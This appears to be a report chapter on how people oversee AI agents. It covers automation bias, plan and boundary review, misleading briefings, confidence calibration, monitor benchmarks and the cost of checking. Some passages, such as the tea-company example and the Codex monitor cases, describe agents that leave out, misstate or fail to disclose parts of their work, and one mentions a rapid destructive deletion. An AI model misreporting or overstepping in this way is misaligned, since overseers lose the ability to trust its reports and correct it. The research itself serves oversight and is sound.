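Poor approvals can have at least three causes, each needing a different remedy. A tired reviewer needs a break. A reviewer who hasn't followed the work needs time to catch up. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer said that even changing a font size took a while in code they hadn't written. The third cause is loss of skill, which means the reviewer can no longer do the job. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session was too quick to be loss of skill.

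The closest evidence that people lose skill comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain it.

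In simulator tests, pilots who relied on cockpit automation retained their ability to control the aircraft better than they retained the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise manual approach. This suggests that the skill fades without use and depends on recent practice, which an employer can provide.

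Shen and Tamkin found in an experiment that AI assistance can affect how well people learn a new software library, depending on how they use it. The result concerns people never acquiring skills, the problem Bainbridge foresaw for the next generation. It doesn't show that experienced programmers get worse.

Some evidence points against a loss of skill. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional training for particular skills, so people can stay competent without doing all the routine work. In the Python experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse at finding defects than occasional users, although the study was too small and too short to detect a slow decline. Loss of skill is still plausible and has good precedents, but nobody has yet measured it in people who supervise AI agents over months or years.

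Software catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, so a firm might reasonably ask why it should pay to preserve the human skill. Gan and Gan address this question with a model of an organization that balances the cost of practice against the cost of missed errors. While a good automated checker works, extra human skill prevents few errors, so the organization lets practice lapse. In their illustration, the best checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3%. When it fails, the organization that relied on it detects 21.5% of errors at first, compared with 75.0% for one that had a weaker checker and kept its people in practice.

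These numbers come from assumptions, not a real organization, and the gap shrinks quickly once retraining starts. The reasoning holds even if nobody is complacent, because a firm that foresees the loss may still accept it to save money. Some regulators therefore require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

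### Moving review to plans and boundaries

If people are bad at judging agents' actions one by one, perhaps they should stop reviewing each one. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes letting agents do routine work on their own within declared limits and involving a person only where human judgment matters. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that people oversee changes to the terms of the delegation instead of single actions. This approach is attractive because the usage data show that people do push back on plans.

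*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what plan review can catch by having 248 people do six everyday tasks with an older agent, built on GPT-3.5. Some could edit its plan, some could correct its steps as it worked, some could do both and some neither. In one task, the plan was faulty because it combined two actions into one step, and the agent left out a transaction. In another, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried out the plan. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

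| Where the fault arose | No involvement | Plan only | Steps only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the plan | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| In the execution | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Reviewing the plan did not help with the error that arose in execution, because the plan contained no error. People who could correct the steps did better, but more than three-quarters of them still ended with the wrong itinerary. Even when the plan was faulty, most people who could edit it did not fix it. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans led users to trust the agent when it was wrong. In a third task, where the plan was flawless, letting people edit it reduced correct results from 95% to 75%.

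Today's agents make fewer such mistakes, so the percentages are out of date, but reviewers still can't see execution errors in a plan. Agents also depart from plans. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four older models repaired software, most of which included a plan in the instructions. The agents skipped, reordered or added steps, some models more than others. GPT-5 mini, for instance, usually tried to fix the fault without reproducing it first. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these departures. The researchers supplied those plans, and an agent may keep more closely to one that it drafted itself and a person approved.

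Several of the 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do and rarely watched it work. One said they just look at the plan and don't care what happens in between. For people who work this way, approving the plan has replaced later checks.

Boundaries avoid this weakness, because software can enforce them during execution. But someone has to set them, and people seem reluctant to. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall they blocked 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or 40%, compared with 59.6% for people who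 were asked to approve each action, though they felt just as much in control.

People may have avoided committing themselves because the rules were broad. A flat ban on spending, for example, would also have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, since no task required private data, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for it. Where people did choose "never", the rule worked every time. The tea company's ban on contacting suppliers is useful in the same way, because it settles the matter before any prompt appears.

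Plan review can also continue while the agent works. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which a failed tool or a material change to the plan triggers a new review. The agent then corrects the work, asks the person or qualifies its conclusion. If the tea company's agent couldn't identify three of the factories and decided to drop the factory column from its table, the owner should hear about it before the agent ranks the firms. This workflow would still miss a mistake the agent doesn't notice, such as a price per hundred in a column of prices per box, because no tool has failed and the plan hasn't changed. The owner can find that mistake only by looking at the table and noticing that one firm appears to charge $36 for a cardboard box.

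## Deferring to a confident automated briefing

After a run of several hours, the owner may not open the table at all. She may instead read a *briefing*, a condensed account, written by an automated system, on which she bases her next decision. Suppose she receives this one:

> I compared seven suppliers and recommend Firm C. It sells food-safe boxes at 36.4 cents including delivery, can supply 10,000 a month and is independent of your current source (94% confidence). The runner-up, Firm E, charges 39 cents. If you approve Firm C, I'll start work on a volume discount.

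A briefing is the weak point in human steering because the person overseeing an agent judges its work by an account the agent wrote. One misunderstanding can distort both the work and the account. If the agent took "independent" to mean "under different owners", it will have chosen a trader on that basis and will then describe the trader as independent. The briefing looks consistent because the same mistake shaped both the choice and the description.

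People who oversee agents can rarely read everything the agents produce. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for under half an hour to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble recovering what an agent had decided and why. In a later survey of 14 researchers, 13 usually skimmed an agent's output for what looked important, 12 asked the agent follow-up questions, and only seven compared the results with their original goal. Follow-up questions help people who know what they are looking for, but they help much less with decisions people don't know the agent made.

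### Five ways a briefing can mislead

The simplest failure is accepting a false statement. Firm C isn't independent, because it buys its boxes from the factory that already makes the owner's. She might learn this by calling the factory, but the sentence gives her no reason to call.

*Missing an omission* is harder to avoid, because the briefing reads just as smoothly with something left out and nothing on the page prompts her to look. Suppose the agent couldn't find out who makes the boxes for three of the seven firms. She had asked it in her brief to list such firms as unconfirmed, but it dropped them from the ranking.

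She may also *consider only the options in the briefing*. It lists Firm C and Firm E, so she compares 36.4 cents with 39 and doesn't consider renting storage and holding three months' stock, which might protect her better than either firm.

Another mistake is *taking fluent or precise wording as evidence*. A language model can write "94%" without having calculated anything, and the extra decimal in 36.4 cents may be there only because the agent averaged two quotations. One way to check whether a number is informative is to ask what would have made it lower. If nothing the agent could have found would have lowered 94% to 70%, the person reading the briefing should ignore the figure.

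The fifth failure, *letting the recommendation become the next instruction*, develops over several rounds. The owner replies "go ahead", and the agent now has the job of getting a volume discount, which she never asked for. To get one, she must buy more from a single firm. The next briefing describes good progress and recommends a two-year contract, and she replies "fine". She has approved every step, but each new aim came from a briefing, and together they have left her more dependent on one factory than when she started.

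Annett and Giordano fear the same problem in military command. The data systems that inform a decision also filter the reports of its effects, so commanders may come to judge success by whether the system's account is consistent. The decision loop then "becomes self-referential". This is an argument from an opinion essay, not a measured result, but the same problem can arise on a smaller scale when a busy person reads a summary that ends with a suggestion.

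### When following a briefing is reasonable

The agent has read hundreds of pages about suppliers that the owner hasn't, so she would be foolish to ignore it. But sensible reliance can look like several bad habits from outside, so each needs its own test.

| | What the person does | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified reliance | Follows a better-informed source as far as its record warrants | Compare the source's accuracy on such claims with hers, and see whether she stops following it when she has a specific reason for doubt |
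| Complacency | Leaves evidence within easy reach unread | Record whether she opens it |
| Automation bias | Gives automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants | Give different people the same wrong advice from a machine and from another source, with the same contrary evidence in view |
| Rubber-stamping | Approves whatever arrives | Reverse the recommendation in a trial briefing and see whether she approves that too |

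Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a flight-simulator study similar to the third test. Pilots faced an engine fire, and a faulty checklist told them to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. With an automated checklist, 75% did so even though their instruments contradicted it, compared with 25% with a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the *weak* form, which overlaps with complacency, a person follows the system without looking at evidence that contradicts it. In the *strong* form, the person looks at that evidence and follows the system anyway. They illustrate the strong form with an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own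 assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

A sceptic could reply that an expert who drops a weak hunch in favour of a usually reliable aid is behaving rationally, even when the aid turns out to be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who judges, without much confidence, that a small-business applicant is creditworthy. The applicant has an irregular income, and the officer knows that the scoring system's training data included too few such people. The system's general accuracy therefore doesn't justify following it in this case. This answer works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the system. It is less clear that all 38 pathology errors were of this kind, since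 nobody recorded how sure the experts were.

People often rubber-stamp recommendations because of the incentives they face. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software predicts behaviour reliably but preferred to use it because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. If an employee must write a page to reject a recommendation but can accept it with one click, she will accept a lot of recommendations, and training her to be more sceptical would not address the cause.

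### People who follow too readily

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for accepting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as a driver does with satellite navigation, but keeps thinking about the whole task.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the assistant randomly gave either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short, confident rationale. People who had the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

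The second figure overstates how much the assistant swayed people, because some would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without it. The comparison with people working alone is better evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, with 1,372 participants. In all three, faulty advice pushed accuracy below that of people without AI. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

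AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when people earned money for accuracy, in experiments using questions that the model almost always got wrong. For someone reading a briefing, this may matter more than the wrong answers themselves. The owner would often be right to conclude "We don't know who makes these boxes," and that conclusion would lead them to ask for more work.

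### Confidence scores that earn their place

The "94%" in the briefing would be useful if the agent's confidence were *calibrated*, meaning that nine in ten of the claims it marks at 90% are true. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with AI recommendations that carried confidence scores. Each person saw both calibrated and miscalibrated scores. Decision accuracy rose by 20% with calibrated scores (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%) and by 2% with miscalibrated ones, which is compatible with no gain.

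Inaccurate confidence scores led people to accept wrong recommendations when confidence was high and reject correct ones when it was low. People also found the system more useful when its confidence was high, so a company that tunes its agents to user ratings has a reason to make briefings sound confident.

Much of the value of a good confidence score is that it helps a person decide what to check. Suppose a briefing rests on 100 claims, and the agent marks 80 of them at 95% and 20 at 50%. If the agent is calibrated, about 4 claims in the first group and 10 in the second are false. An owner with time to check 20 claims can check the doubtful ones and find about 10 of the 14 errors. If the agent marks everything at 95%, she has to pick 20 at random and will find about three. Marking every claim at 86% would be calibrated but no more help to her, so the scores also need to separate strong claims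 from weak ones.

### People who don't follow enough

Confident advice doesn't always win. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, paid people online to classify statements as true or false. Some saw an assessment from GPT-4o, which the researchers had calibrated. If the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at x, a person who simply follows it is right with probability

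max{x, 1 − x}

so she is right 95% of the time when x is 0.95, and also when it is 0.05. Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x), the share of correct answers among people who had seen the score x. When the AI was confident, V(x) was significantly lower than max{x, 1 − x}. People would have done better to stop thinking and copy the AI.

Participants gave the AI's score about the right weight, but they gave too much weight to what they knew, or thought they knew. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. These findings are consistent, because a person can gather less information and still trust it too much. The reduced effort had only a small effect on the quality of participants' own information.

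The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's score on those statements barely improved accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

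This is a strong argument against having a person second-guess every factual claim in a briefing, but it applies less well to the rest of it. The researchers could calibrate the AI because they had a database of statements with known answers, and there is no such database for whether the owner would accept a shared cardboard mill.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both kinds of mistake. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy. After each answer they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education from a study Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

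In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, civilians switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3% after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. The two groups failed to switch to correct advice at nearly the same rate (45.1% of all trials with AI advice for civilians and 44.4% for cadets). These last two figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

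Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training may explain the difference, though they don't claim to have shown it. Skill is another possible explanation, since people who can do the task have less need to change their answers. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while civilians got 52%, barely above chance. But the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores. Timing may also matter, because the groups took part three years apart and ChatGPT was released in between.

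The cadets switched more often when they had read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made practically no difference. The information about testing barely affected civilians, who switched in 11.7% of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and 11.4% when it was still in testing. In the full nine-country sample, a little knowledge of AI made people more prone to automation bias, a pattern similar to the overconfidence of beginners.

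### What tips people one way or the other

Operators can cause deaths by accepting an automated system's wrong classification or by rejecting a correct one. During the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile crews followed their system's threat classifications and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, although they had seen that some displays were wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

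The experiments probably had different results in large part because only some participants had their own answer when the advice arrived. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the assistant before they had worked on a puzzle, and most of those who asked accepted its answer. The cadets and civilians had to commit to an answer first, and even the civilians usually kept theirs. The fact-checkers relied too heavily on their own information. This explanation remains a guess because the tasks differ in many other ways. If it is right, the owner may wrongly dismiss a correct price that surprises her, since she probably has a view on what a box should cost. She has no view on who supplies Firm C, so she is likely to accept whatever the briefing contains about that.

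Her sense of how well she has checked the work is also unreliable. After the programming experiment that compared no specification with two templates, Onagh and Nayebi asked participants how many of the hidden tests their code would pass. Those who had written no specification overestimated by about 23 percentage points. With the light template, participants overestimated by 6 points, and with the fuller template they underestimated by 22, so their estimates were almost as inaccurate as with no specification. But overestimating can do more harm, because trusting bad code can have worse consequences than the extra checking that comes from doubting good code.

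Asking "Did I check this more carefully than I usually do?" may be more useful than asking "Am I confident?" In the study of silent defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, people's ratings of their own thoroughness distinguished the defects they fixed from those they missed, but their confidence didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed another rated their thoroughness, on average, nearly one point higher out of five on the task they got right. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they missed it), and they spent more of that time not typing, presumably reading or thinking.

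### What is wrong with deferring, apart from the errors

Jovchevski and colleagues think that strong automation bias does harm beyond the few errors people might accept from a system that is usually right.

One of their arguments concerns autonomy, which they describe as acting on beliefs that are in some sense one's own. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges and that the patient has smoked for years. She knows that both are warning signs and concludes that the nodule needs investigation. But the system marks it as benign, and she discharges the patient against her own judgment. This argument doesn't cover someone who was unsure and decided, on reflection, to trust the system more than herself. For her, they set the weaker condition that her trust must respond to evidence. She needn't abandon a good system after one mistake, but if it keeps making errors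 and her trust never changes, she is no longer exercising judgment about it.

Their other argument is that someone who makes a decision with grave consequences should be able to give the people it affects reasons that bear on the case. Telling a patient who asks about a nodule that "there was evidence against it, but the system is usually right" only gives the patient a reason to trust the system. They argue that keeping a human in the loop loses its moral point if nobody is going to weigh the evidence. They also consider an error that comes from deference more troubling than the same error by a machine that people had openly authorized to decide.

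That last claim is debatable, since the patient is equally ill either way. The argument about reasons is stronger, but insisting on human judgment where a system clearly outperforms people will produce some wrong decisions that copying the system would have avoided. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be right when a system is significantly more reliable and people can't check it in reasonable time. The moral stakes are low for cardboard boxes, but they would rise if a briefing advised the owner to end her contract with the present supplier because of a failed hygiene inspection. She would then owe the supplier an answer if it asked which inspection it had failed.

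### Why an explanation may not help

The European Union's AI Act specifically requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of their tendency toward automation bias. The National Law Review reports that, after an amendment in July 2026, the duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027 or, for some, 2 August 2028. Many designers would go beyond the modest goal of awareness and have the system explain its output.

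*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 people who estimated prices with AI help. Some also saw which features had led the AI to its estimate. These explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer cases in which people dropped a correct judgment for a wrong recommendation. But seeming more transparent also made people think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more such cases. The researchers found no comparable effects when the AI was right and the person wrong. They randomly assigned the explanations but not the trust or the sense of responsibility, so the evidence that explanations can both reduce and increase these errors is stronger than the evidence for how they do so.

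Older results are similar. In one study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, an explanation of why an automated aid might err increased people's trust in it, even though they had learned that it had made twice as many errors as they had.

The owner can use evidence to check whether a claim is true, but an explanation only gives her reasons to believe it. If the agent writes that Firm C is independent because it has its own premises and management, she still has only the agent's word. If it attaches the page that names Firm C's factory, as her brief asked, she can check the claim herself. The evidence still has to bear on her question. When Wen and colleagues tested research agents with vague questions, the agents gave sound citations but answered slightly different questions.

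### Finding the choices nobody reported

Evidence attached to claims can't expose what the briefing leaves out. For that, someone or something has to read the record of the run. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for *monitors*, which are models that examine an agent's work and pick out the choices a person should verify. It has three tests with 100 examples each:

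- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete several requirements from the description of a program that still implements them. The monitor must find the behaviour that the description no longer settles, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, they change five documented behaviours of a program in such a way that its existing tests still pass. The monitor must work out what changed.
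- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real coding session up to the moment when the user objected to something. It must identify the choice behind the objection.

The researchers gave eight models either the raw material or a version organized by their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a coding session, the graph groups each request with the agent's actions and response, and links to every original passage. Ordinary code builds the graph without calling a model. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

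| Test | What the score measures | Raw material | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Understanding what changed | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the choice the user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

Even good models therefore miss a large share of what a person would want to know, and organizing the evidence helps only somewhat. Relevant evidence is harder to find in long records. In FeedbackTrace, three models working from the raw record found at least one relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. The test may also overstate how well monitors perform, since it includes only choices that a user noticed and disliked.

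Such a monitor can still be useful. The researchers built one into the coding agent Codex and ran five research tasks based on real problems. In one, a check of an outside service passed only because it reused stored responses, so the live connection remained untested. In another, a new method beat the old one after receiving a larger search budget. Codex disclosed none of the five problems to the user without the monitor and all five with it. These cases were selected, so they show what a monitor can do but not how often it will do it. At the tea company, a monitor would read the agent's notes rather than its briefing and tell the owner that three firms had disappeared from the ranking.

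Atlas, the system that Suh and colleagues built, helps a person do the reconstruction herself. It displays a finished run as a tree that starts from the goal. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, and each links to the papers, experiments and findings it produced. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat log and a document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and contained about 22 postponed options and six rejected ones.

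Suh and colleagues found the largest differences in how well participants thought they understood the agent's decisions (a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without) and in how confidently they could choose a next step. The ordinary log contained the same decisions, but participants found the rejected options practically invisible in it. Eight of the 14 treated the abandoned branches as a list of things they might still try. Revisiting those branches is a direct remedy for inherited framing, because the storage idea might be on one that the agent dismissed in its first ten minutes.

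However, all these gains are self-reported. Nobody tested whether Atlas users would find a planted error, and in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a better display made people more confident but not more accurate. Some participants found the ordinary workspace just as useful for judging whether a finding served the research goal.

### A second source and a first opinion

The owner can also check with a second source. Suppose the agent and the second source are each wrong about one factory in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same factory one time in a hundred. If the second source repeats half of the agent's mistakes, both will be wrong one time in twenty. A second agent that reads the first one's briefing will repeat most of its mistakes, and one that starts afresh but finds the same trader's website may not do much better. The owner could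 get information that isn't on any website by phoning her present factory and asking whether it supplies Firm C.

An easier habit is to form an opinion before reading the recommendation, as Mitchell and colleagues also advise. Dissanayake and colleagues call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a device that makes people engage with a problem before or while they receive AI help. The cadets, civilians and pathologists all gave their own answer first and mostly resisted bad advice, though none of those studies tested whether the order mattered. The fact-checkers illustrate a possible drawback, which is that people tend to overrate an opinion they already have. The habit therefore makes most sense for questions the owner can answer better than the agent, mainly those about her own purpose. Before reading the briefing, she can write down what would make a recommendation useless to her, such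 as "it comes from the same factory", and then check the briefing against it.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose building similar interruptions into the system. A *reflection machine* prompts the person to think critically before accepting an output. A *defeater* warns that a particular output may be unreliable, for instance because the only source for a factory's name is the seller. They limit both to tasks without severe time pressure. These prompts could easily become as ineffective as approval prompts, at which testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a system should probably use them sparingly. Some evidence also supports holding people accountable. In an experiment Jovchevski and colleagues cite, people who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy acted on bad advice less often and missed less of what the system hadn't flagged.

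None of this stops a recommendation from becoming the next instruction, because that can happen even when every claim in the briefing is true. The simplest protection is for the owner to write the next instruction herself instead of answering "go ahead", using the same form as her first instruction and starting with the purpose. To state the purpose of a volume discount from Firm C, she would have to explain how buying more boxes from one firm protects her against a breakdown at one factory.

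## How much human steering is enough

An owner who writes every instruction herself spends some of the attention she hoped to save by delegating. She can spend it in four ways:

- *How much she specifies* before the work starts.
- *How often she checks* while it runs.
- *How closely she looks* when she checks.
- *Which decisions she keeps* for herself.

More of one kind of steering can partly make up for less of another. Because only the owner can place an order, a bad recommendation wastes some hours of work but doesn't fill her storeroom with the wrong boxes, so she can check less often. But if she looks only at the price column, she will miss the shared factory however often she checks.

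### A model of checking

A simple model with invented figures illustrates how to calculate the trade-off between checking often and checking closely. Suppose an agent works for the tea company indefinitely, tracking suppliers and prices, and the owner checks its work every T hours. Each check costs c. Drift begins at a rate of r per hour, each hour off mission costs w, and a check detects existing drift with probability q.

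She makes 1/T checks per hour, so checking costs c/T per hour. Drift can begin at any moment between two checks, so the next check comes T/2 hours later on average. If she misses the drift then, the agent stays off mission for another T hours, until the check after that. She needs 1/q checks on average to notice it, which is 1/q − 1 more than the first. The expected time off mission is therefore

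T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

and the total cost per hour of agent work is

c/T + w r T(1/q − 1/2)

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, so the best interval is

T = √(c / (w r (1/q − 1/2)))

This holds when drift is rare, because the calculation ignores the fact that work already off mission can't start to drift.

Suppose a check takes the owner 15 minutes (c = 0.25 hours), each hour of off-mission work takes her an hour to put right (w = 1), and drift begins about once every 50 hours (r = 0.02).

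| Situation | Best interval | Cost per hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Every check notices drift (q = 1) | 5 hours | 0.10 |
| One check in four notices it (q = 0.25) | 1.9 hours | 0.26 |
| She looks for 30 minutes and notices it three times in four (c = 0.5, q = 0.75) | 5.5 hours | 0.18 |
| One check in four notices it, but a better brief halves the drift (q = 0.25, r = 0.01) | 2.7 hours | 0.19 |

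The supervisor loses six minutes to steering and its failures for each hour the agent works if her checks are perfect. With poor checks she loses about 16 minutes, even though she checks more than twice as often. If she spends twice as long on each poor check and triples her chance of noticing drift, she can check less often and still lose less time overall.

She doesn't need to get the interval exactly right. With perfect checks, halving or doubling the five-hour interval raises the loss only from 0.10 to 0.125. Misjudging how much she notices increases the loss more. If she checks every five hours because she thinks she notices everything, but she notices only a quarter, the loss is 0.40.

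A checker who often misses drift should look more often at work that never ends, but may as well leave a ten-hour job alone until it is finished. Suppose a job lasts H hours and the owner will read the result carefully at the end anyway. Drift begins in the first half with a probability of about rH/2, and noticing it at the midpoint saves the remaining H/2 hours, so one check halfway saves about q w r H²/4 on average. With the same figures, this exceeds the cost of the check only if the job lasts more than about 7 hours with perfect checks, or 14 hours if the owner notices drift one time in four.

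Frequent checks can also make each check worse, and checking more often doesn't fix inattention caused by too many checks. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts. Suppose the owner's chance of noticing drift is q = T/(T + 5), so that she notices half of it when she checks every five hours and about 28% when she checks every 1.9 hours. The expected time off mission is then T/2 + 5. The extra five hours don't depend on how often she checks, so the best interval is again five hours, with a loss of 0.20, compared with 0.25 if she checks every 1.9 hours.

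Two assumptions matter more than the figures. The first is that every check is a new chance to notice the problem, but an owner who never thinks to ask which factory makes the boxes will miss the shared factory however many times they check. The second is that damage builds up steadily by the hour. That assumption fails for the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, too fast for any practical schedule of checks.

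### What attention costs at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by doing more *meta-work*, which means monitoring agents' work and building tools to see what agents are doing.

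Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of work, according to a summary by a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). In a 40-hour week, 22% is nearly nine hours. If an employee's agents work 240 hours that week, that leaves a little over two minutes of meta-work for each hour of agent work, far less than the invented figures above would require. The comparison is rough because it combines averages that may cover different groups of staff, but it shows how little attention people can give each hour of agent work.

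The same summary reports that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. This doesn't necessarily mean people should be less involved. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and if an employee ends the wait by approving a plan unread, the company saves agent time but loses the employee's judgment. The waiting matters more when people have urgent work or few tasks that only they can do.

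Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. In the checking model, one person working full-time with perfect checks could supervise 20 agents. Someone who notices drift one time in four could supervise seven, with no time left to fix anything.

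The Korean summary describes a comparison of 192 Anthropic engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. The company deleted or reverted agent-written code about as often as human-written code, which is some encouraging evidence that thin supervision there hasn't done visible harm. However, the engineers weren't randomly assigned to use agents. Code can also survive for months because it works, even if nobody needed it, so the deletion rate is better evidence of whether the code was well made than of whether it served the right aims.

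### Work that a computer can check

How much people need to steer depends heavily on how they can tell whether the work succeeded. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes fully check whether it did.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People did hardly any steering during the work, and the model reportedly solved or made progress on about one in eleven problems. That rate would be far too low for most jobs, but it is acceptable here because a failed attempt does no damage and people can separate the proofs from the failures afterwards.

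People had nevertheless contributed a great deal before the model started. Someone had formulated each problem, often precisely enough to settle what would count as a solution. OpenAI chose which problems to try and which results to release. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project. Readers still have to check the others. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

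The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, involved more guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude and released it in November 2026. He chose the problem and judged which routes were promising. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By the end, he no longer had to keep up with the details.

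He could safely give up control because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof was 17 million lines long. At one line a second, a person would need more than six months of nonstop reading to get through it, yet Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is short, so a few experts can examine it closely while the computer checks the rest.

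The tea company can't check its recommendation this way. A program could confirm that every price is below 40 cents, but there is no formal version of "protects us against a breakdown" that the owner could inspect once and then rely on.

### Research tasks and the choice of experiments

AI research lies between these cases, because researchers can measure some of what they want. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's November figures cover tasks that people had delegated to agents, which completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Researchers had already decided that each task was worth doing and suitable for an agent. The figure therefore measures how often agents finish such tasks, not what share of research they could do alone.

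Success also varied greatly by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users). Engineers can test inference code for speed and correct output, so a good test evidently doesn't make a task easy, but it does let people find out with little effort when the agent has failed.

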